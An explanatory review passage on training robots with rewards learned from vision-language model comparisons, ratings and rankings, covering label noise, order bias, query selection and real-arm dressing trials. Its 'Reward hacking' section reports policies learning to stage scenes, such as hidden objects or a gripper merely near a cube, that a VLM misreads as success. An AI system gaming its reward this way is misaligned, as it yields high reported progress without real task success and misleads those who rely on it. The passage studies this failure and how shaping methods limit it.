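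The expert data is almost useless for judging the labels, because a constant reward did just as well. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the source of the team's constant-reward baseline, had already reported that trivial rewards often produce expert performance when all the data comes from experts. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained policies on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward, and many still did well. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and if all of that behaviour is good, staying close to it is enough to do well. A wrong reward did more damage when the recordings were more varied.

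The simulation results are harder to interpret because the team reused labels that Gemini-Pro had produced for the 2024 study. The compared images presumably came from that study's training runs and not from the fixed recordings, so the reward model may have learned from a wider range of situations than the recordings contained.

### What happens when labels are wrong

To find out how many errors the system could tolerate, Venkataraman and colleagues computed labels from the true reward and reversed some of them at random. They also ran a version in which a label was more likely to be wrong when the two states were similar, to imitate the errors that Wang's team had found in VLMs. These are the success rates for Open Drawer:

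| Data | True reward | 25% wrong | 50% wrong | 75% wrong | Errors concentrated on similar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The team concluded that the system was robust to 25% wrong labels, which holds for most of the combinations they tested, including Open Drawer with random data. On Open Drawer with medium data, however, the success rate fell to 0.52, compared with 0.85 with the VLM's own labels. One possible reason is that a VLM can abstain when two images look alike, whereas a reversed label is always wrong.

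The expert row again shows that a policy can do well on good data despite a bad reward. With 75% of labels wrong, the reward model mostly learns that a closed drawer is better than an open one, yet the policy still opened the drawer 92% of the time. On random data, the policy scored 0.51 with half the labels wrong, much better than with a constant reward, even though such labels contain no information. A reward model trained on noise can apparently improve the policy by luck, and three runs aren't enough to rule that out.

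Concentrating the errors on similar states reduced success on random data to zero, probably because a robot moving at random rarely opens the drawer far, so most pairs are similar and most of their labels may have been wrong. The team didn't report what share of labels this procedure reversed, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from where the errors fell and how much from how many there were. The effect also varied by task. On Straighten Rope with random data, concentrated errors gave a return of 17.6, better than the 14.6 with half the labels wrong.

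### Dressing a real arm

For the real-world test, a robot had to pull one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. The recordings came from the human study in *One Policy to Dress Them All* (2023), which covered 510 dressing trials with 17 participants. Venkataraman's team used 485 recorded attempts containing 26,158 steps. The policy controlling the robot had been trained in simulation and didn't transfer perfectly to the real world, so some attempts failed. GPT-4o, a 2024 VLM, compared 4,000 randomly chosen pairs of images.

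The team compared the resulting policy with 3D Diffusion Policy, which learns to copy recorded movements from point clouds. They measured the dressed ratio, the fraction of the arm's length that the sleeve covered at the end. They tested each method five times with each of three garments, first on a manikin and then on a second robot's arm that stood in for a human arm. The manikin and the second robot's arm stayed still, and the dressing robot started each attempt already holding the garment.

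On the manikin, Offline RL-VLM-F and 3D Diffusion Policy both reached about 0.9. On the robot arm, which was shaped unlike any arm in the recordings, Offline RL-VLM-F averaged 0.83 and 3D Diffusion Policy averaged 0.32. 3D Diffusion Policy kept moving forward instead of following the angle of the forearm, and the sleeve often got stuck. The team suggests that Offline RL-VLM-F did better because it optimised progress on the task instead of imitating every recording, including the failures.

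That is plausible, but the two policies used different learning algorithms, and only one of them used a reward. The team didn't run implicit Q-learning with a constant reward on the real robot, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the VLM's labels.

The labels contained several kinds of mistakes. From some camera angles, GPT-4o did not detect that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. Early in an attempt, the cloth had moved so little that the VLM often misjudged the progress. In one case it described a hanger that wasn't there. Pairs of images from neighbouring moments produced noisy labels, so the team compared only images at least a set number of steps apart.

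*Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, provides the missing comparison between sources of labels, though on a small scale. In this study, a robot dressed people who moved their arms. The team took a policy trained in simulation and fine-tuned it on 192 real attempts. The reward model learned from 4,000 VLM labels and 4,000 labels from a rule that labels the later of two images from the same attempt as better. This rule works when dressing goes smoothly, but it rewards the passage of time when the sleeve is stuck. The team also subtracted a penalty for force, measured at the robot's gripper, from the reward.

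They then trained policies with 8,000 labels from each source alone and tested all three versions on three participants, with three arm movements each. The sleeve covered an average of 87% of the arm with mixed labels, 84% with VLM labels alone and 77% with the time rule alone. All three policies used the same learning algorithm, so the difference is easier to attribute to the labels than in the earlier trial. But each average comes from only nine attempts, and the time rule, which needs no VLM, came within seven percentage points of the VLM labels.

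## Where the labels fail and how later methods respond

### Queries wasted on similar images

In 2024, the VLM already had trouble comparing images that look almost alike, and random sampling produces many such pairs. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by rerunning RL-VLM-F with InternVL3-78B, an open VLM. RL-VLM-F needed 1,640 queries before the robot could open a drawer in 30% of attempts, and the VLM abstained on 55.5% of those queries. SPEAR, the team's own method, needed 960 queries, with 29.6% abstentions. The two methods therefore used similar numbers of labels, 729 for RL-VLM-F and 676 for SPEAR. SPEAR took 9.1 hours and RL-VLM-F took 13.6, mainly because SPEAR sent fewer queries that the VLM couldn't answer.

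The team also tested how the difference between two images affects the answer. They took frames from a successful demonstration of each of four tasks and asked five open VLMs which frame showed more progress, with a prompt that encouraged caution. These are the averages:

| Gap between the two frames | Abstentions | Correct when the VLM chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
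| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

Image pairs that are further apart are easier to compare, and the vision-language model labels them more reliably. But images from demonstrations are easier to label than those from real training, because the later frame in a successful attempt nearly always shows more progress, while an untrained robot produces many images with no obvious order.

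SPEAR gives each candidate pair $\xi$ a score and prefers pairs with high scores:

$$\text{score}(\xi) = D(\xi) \times I(\xi).$$

$D(\xi)$ is the predicted probability that the VLM will choose an image instead of abstaining. A small network predicts this from the VLM's image features and keeps learning from the VLM's answers during training. $I(\xi)$ estimates how much the reward model would learn from the answer. It is the entropy (uncertainty) of the average prediction across plausible reward models minus the average entropy of their individual predictions, and it's high when those predictions differ.

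Suppose three reward models give the first image an 80%, 50% and 20% chance of being better. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The individual entropies average 0.81 bits, so $I$ is 0.19. If all three models gave 50%, $I$ would be zero, because their predictions would be the same. SPEAR also spreads each batch over different kinds of pairs, so that the 40 queries aren't nearly identical.

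To compare selection rules without querying the VLM, the team used a program that abstained and made mistakes at similar rates. On the drawer task, random pairs gave 14.0% success at the end of training, choosing by $I$ alone gave 21.0%, choosing by $D$ alone gave 69.7%, and using both gave 80.7%. Results varied a lot between runs, so the gain from adding $I$ to $D$ is uncertain, but avoiding unanswerable pairs clearly mattered more than finding informative ones. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) reports a similar effect when a VLM ranks three images at a time. Success on its drawer task rose from 27% with random images to 93% with images from different stages of the task, though each version had only three runs.

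Wu's team also ran full comparisons with the VLM on six MetaWorld tasks. SPEAR's final success rate averaged 88.9%, compared with 65.1% for RL-VLM-F. The difference was largest on opening a drawer (86.4% against 33.9%) and pressing a button (67.0% against 17.9%). Both methods closed doors and drawers nearly every time.

SPEAR also explored differently in these runs, so better pairs don't explain the whole difference. Its robot started with a warm-up reward, a program that the VLM wrote in the style of Text2Reward, and switched to the learned reward once the warm-up reward stopped rising. It also mixed in stretches of random movement. In tests with the simulated labeller on the drawer task, removing both exploration aids cut final success from 88.3% to 24.8%. The warm-up program needs measurements such as the distance between two objects, which RL-VLM-F's reward did not need.

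The rerun may also have disadvantaged RL-VLM-F because it used 40 queries per 10,000 steps, compared with 40 per 4,000 in the original MetaWorld experiments. PEBBLE averaged only 51.4% even with ground-truth preferences, which suggests that something other than label errors, probably poor exploration, held back many of these runs.

SPEAR's last test trained one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot through live practice, whereas the dressing robot had learned from recordings. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller VLM running on a local workstation, made 20 comparisons after every 500 steps. Training converged after 720 comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball. At about a second per step, the drawer task took more than five hours of practice, and a person had to put the object back after every 50 steps. These runs show that live training is feasible, but not how much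 SPEAR's changes helped, because the team reported no success rates and didn't run RL-VLM-F on the robot.

### A preference for the second image

Wu and colleagues first tried the original RL-VLM-F prompt and found that the VLM disproportionately favoured whichever image came second. It also attributed details of one image to the other. In their replacement, the VLM analyses each image separately before comparing them, and the prompt encourages it to abstain when the evidence is weak. They report that this largely removed both problems.

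Müller and Kudenko measured the order bias of Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter VLM, using their own one-step prompt. They took 100 images from each of four MetaWorld tasks and asked about every pair in both orders. A VLM that judged only the content would choose the second image about half the time. Ovis2 chose it in at least 80% of its answers on every task, and in 9,361 out of 10,000 on the window task. It therefore picked the same image in both orders for at most 639 of the 4,950 window pairs. Its accuracy on the four tasks was between 48% and 59%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the second image. Qwen3-VL-8B showed no such consistent bias in a simulated kitchen, and its accuracy there was 60% to 75%.

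Order bias shrinks the differences between learned rewards but doesn't reverse them, because each image is as likely to come first as second. Suppose a VLM picks the second image regardless of content 80% of the time and judges correctly the other 20%. It will be right in 60% of cases, and the two images' rewards will end up only $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, apart. A program could ask about each pair in both orders and discard contradictory answers, but this would double the number of queries.

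### Ratings instead of comparisons

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, and an abstention provides none. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* therefore returns to judging one piece of behaviour at a time. Its method, ERL-VLM, asks the VLM to rate each piece, for example as "bad", "average" or "good". When both methods used Gemini-1.5-Pro as the judge, ERL-VLM beat RL-VLM-F on six of seven task groups and did about as well on the seventh, opening a drawer.

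The difference was largest in ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks such as putting an egg in a fridge, where RL-VLM-F learned almost nothing. The budget was 1,500 queries for 20 tasks, or 75 per task, which is very few for comparisons. ERL-VLM also got more data from each query, because it collected a rating for every transition in a short sequence of images, while a comparison of two sequences produced a single label. The result therefore shows that ratings make better use of a small query budget, but not that each rating is more accurate.

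ERL-VLM changes both the question and the training in ways that address the failure of VLM Score, whose reward model learned to predict zero for every drawer. Its question uses only a few classes, which are easier to apply consistently than a fine scale. Four classes gave worse results than two or three. Two worked best for sweeping a cube into a hole, which is either done or not, and three worked best for a drawer, which can be partly open.

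The reward model also learns where one class ends and the next begins. Let $R$ be the predicted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$ be the boundaries of class $i$. The probability of that class is proportional to

$$e^{-(R - B_i)(R - B_{i+1})},$$

where the exponent is positive only if $R$ lies between the boundaries. The program sets the boundaries so that the share of predictions in each class matches the VLM's ratings. This fails if a batch contains nothing but "bad" examples, so ERL-VLM draws every training batch from all the classes and gives rare ones more weight.

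Finally, ERL-VLM replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with mean absolute error, which is less sensitive to wrong labels. If the reward model gives the labelled class a probability of $p$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The mean absolute error is $2(1-p)$, which never exceeds 2. A label that the model considers very unlikely ($p = 0.01$) has almost seven times the cross-entropy loss of one it considers as likely as not ($p = 0.5$), but only about twice the absolute error. This change helped more than balancing the batches. Müller and Kudenko found no such benefit for comparisons, perhaps because Ovis2's order bias already tends to cancel out.

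Ratings have a drawback too, because they can miss partial progress. If the VLM rates both a closed drawer and a slightly open one "bad", the robot can't learn from those labels that the second is better, whereas it could from a comparison of the two.

### Rankings and relative rewards

Katkuri and colleagues kept the idea of comparison but asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, to rank three, four or five images at once. They trained the reward model with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. For images ranked from best ($x_1$) to worst ($x_K$), it gives the probability

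$$P(x_1 \succ \dots \succ x_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

This treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best image, then of the best of those left, and so on. The team also tried splitting each ranking into pairs (ten for a ranking of five images) and training on those with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

The table shows average success over five runs of 100,000 steps, with four comparisons or rankings per training round. For each ranking method, it gives the best result among the three list lengths. The oracle used the simulator's information instead of a VLM.

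| Method | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| One-step comparison | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Plackett-Luce, best length | 86% | 54% | 41% |
| Rankings split into pairs, best length | 89% | 52% | 45% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Picking the best of three lengths favours the rankings, and results varied widely between runs. RL-VLM-F's success on Door Close, for example, ranged from 0% to 95%. No difference between the two ways of training on rankings was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Rankings are workable, but there is no good evidence yet that they are better than pairs.

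RL-VLM-F reached 92% on the drawer with only 728 comparisons, so learning from comparisons evidently doesn't always take thousands of labels, at least with a newer VLM, a simple task and a camera pointed at the drawer. The one-step version did about as well with half as many VLM calls, which suggests that a separate analysis stage matters less than it did in 2024. *VLM-AR3L* found that the value of this stage depends on the VLM. GPT-4.1-nano was generally more accurate when it described the images first, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did well with a single direct question.

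VLM-AR3L also addresses a limitation of any reward that gives each image a fixed value. Suppose a robot has to keep moving clockwise around a ring, passing points A, B and C. Each step forward is progress, so the rewards would have to satisfy $r(A) < r(B) < r(C) < r(A)$, which is impossible. In a simple simulation of this task, an agent trained on relative rewards succeeded where one trained on fixed values failed.

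VLM-AR3L uses the VLM's labels to train two networks. One gives each image a value, as in RL-VLM-F. The other compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and returns 1 for progress, -1 for a setback and 0 if the change is unclear. It compares the images in both orders and returns 0 unless the results agree. The final reward is the average of the two outputs. Training the second network worked better than asking the VLM about progress at every step, whereas the Google team found that direct scoring worked better for summaries.

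VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both achieved 100% success on six control and manipulation tasks. This is weak evidence about which is better because the study counted only each run's best checkpoint, and even the CLIP reward reached 100% on three of the tasks. In Minecraft, however, VLM-AR3L succeeded in 95% of attempts to milk a cow and 85% of attempts to fight a spider, compared with 50% and 53% for RL-VLM-F. A first-person view changes whenever the player turns, so a single image is often a poor measure of progress. RL-VLM-F's simpler reward may be enough for a drawer seen from a fixed camera.

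### Reward hacking

A wrong label does more damage if the policy can find the situation that causes it and return there. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *SOLE-R1* when they trained a robot solely on progress estimates that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, two leading models of 2025, made from its camera images. The robot reached at least 50% success on seven of 40 tasks with GPT-5 and on five with Gemini-3-Pro. Many of the failures were reward hacking, with high estimated progress but almost no true success.

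The team reviewed 100 attempts and assigned each failure a main cause. In 42% of GPT-5's failures and 38% of Gemini-3-Pro's, the main cause was that the model mistakenly detected success. For example, it mistook an object hidden from view for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for one holding it, and the policies learned to create such scenes.

Schroeder and colleagues didn't test RL-VLM-F, which uses a VLM to compare images rather than score each one. If a VLM scores every image too high, its comparisons are unaffected because only the order matters. It may also prefer a real success to a false one when it sees them side by side. Early in training, however, there may be no real successes to compare. A VLM that mistakes a hidden cube for a lifted one will then repeatedly prefer the hidden cube, and the reward model will learn to reward hiding it. New labels can correct the reward model's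 own mistakes, but they won't correct this one because they come from the same VLM.

Müller and Kudenko limit the damage by using the learned preferences only as hints. Their method, VLM-PBRS, trains the robot on a true reward for having the object in its goal position, and adds potential-based reward shaping. The trained preference model provides a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how promising state $s$ is. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then earns an extra reward of

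$$F_t = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The method sets the potential of the final state to zero, so the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the robot does. Since this changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, the best policy under the true reward remains the best. In RL-VLM-F, a robot that reaches a position that looks misleadingly good can collect a high reward there at every step. With shaping, the robot is rewarded once for reaching that position and loses that reward later.

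In tests on MetaWorld and the simulated kitchen, the team also added RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the true reward. This worked about as well as VLM-PBRS for opening a window and a microwave, but interfered with learning to press a button, turn on a burner and flip a light switch. VLM-PBRS improved on the true reward alone in all five tasks. When the team gave VLM-PBRS a simulated labeller that was always wrong, the robot learned to open a door more slowly at first but eventually did better than with the true reward alone, possibly because the wrong labels made it explore more.

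The guarantee covers which policy is best but not how soon the robot finds it. VLM-PBRS also needs a way to detect success. A simulator or a sensor on a drawer can do this easily, but success is much harder to detect with folded cloth, where RL-VLM-F is most useful.

In PrefVLM, a 2025 method, the VLM labels the pairs it is confident about, and people label the uncertain ones. This should help with pairs of similar images. It is less likely to catch false successes, because a VLM can be confident about something it has misperceived.

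### One reward model for many tasks

RL-VLM-F trains a new reward model for every task. Several 2026 projects instead train one large reward model in advance and use it on tasks it hasn't seen. Robometer, for example, still learns from comparisons, in this case of whole trajectories, but does so before the robot starts practising.

Schroeder and colleagues' SOLE-R1 model estimates progress directly. It's a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that receives the goal, the first image, the most recent images and its previous estimate. It describes what has changed and gives a progress value between -100 and 100. The team trained it on 1.2 million examples of such reasoning from about 41,000 robot videos, along with more general visual data. For real videos, they assumed that progress increased with time, and they reversed some sections to show progress being lost. For simulated videos, they inserted random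 actions into successful attempts and calculated the true progress.

With SOLE-R1 as the only source of reward, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks. When SOLE-R1 failed, it usually gave too little reward to learn from, rather than rewarding false successes. The simulated failures in its training data seem to be an important reason for this, since reward hacking became much more common without them.

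In the same tests, Robometer and two similar models exceeded 40% success on four MetaWorld tasks and scored close to zero elsewhere. These numbers come from the developers of a competing model, and the test was demanding because the robots started from random movements, with no demonstrations and no adjustment to the task. Still, the results suggest that a reward model trained on many robots can fail on a new scene. RL-VLM-F's reward model is much narrower, but it keeps receiving labels for the current policy's behavior.

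PLARE, another 2025 method, drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. This avoids the errors that come from fitting a reward model to those preferences, but the policy still learns from the VLM's mistakes. There is also no separate reward model to score the steps between queries.
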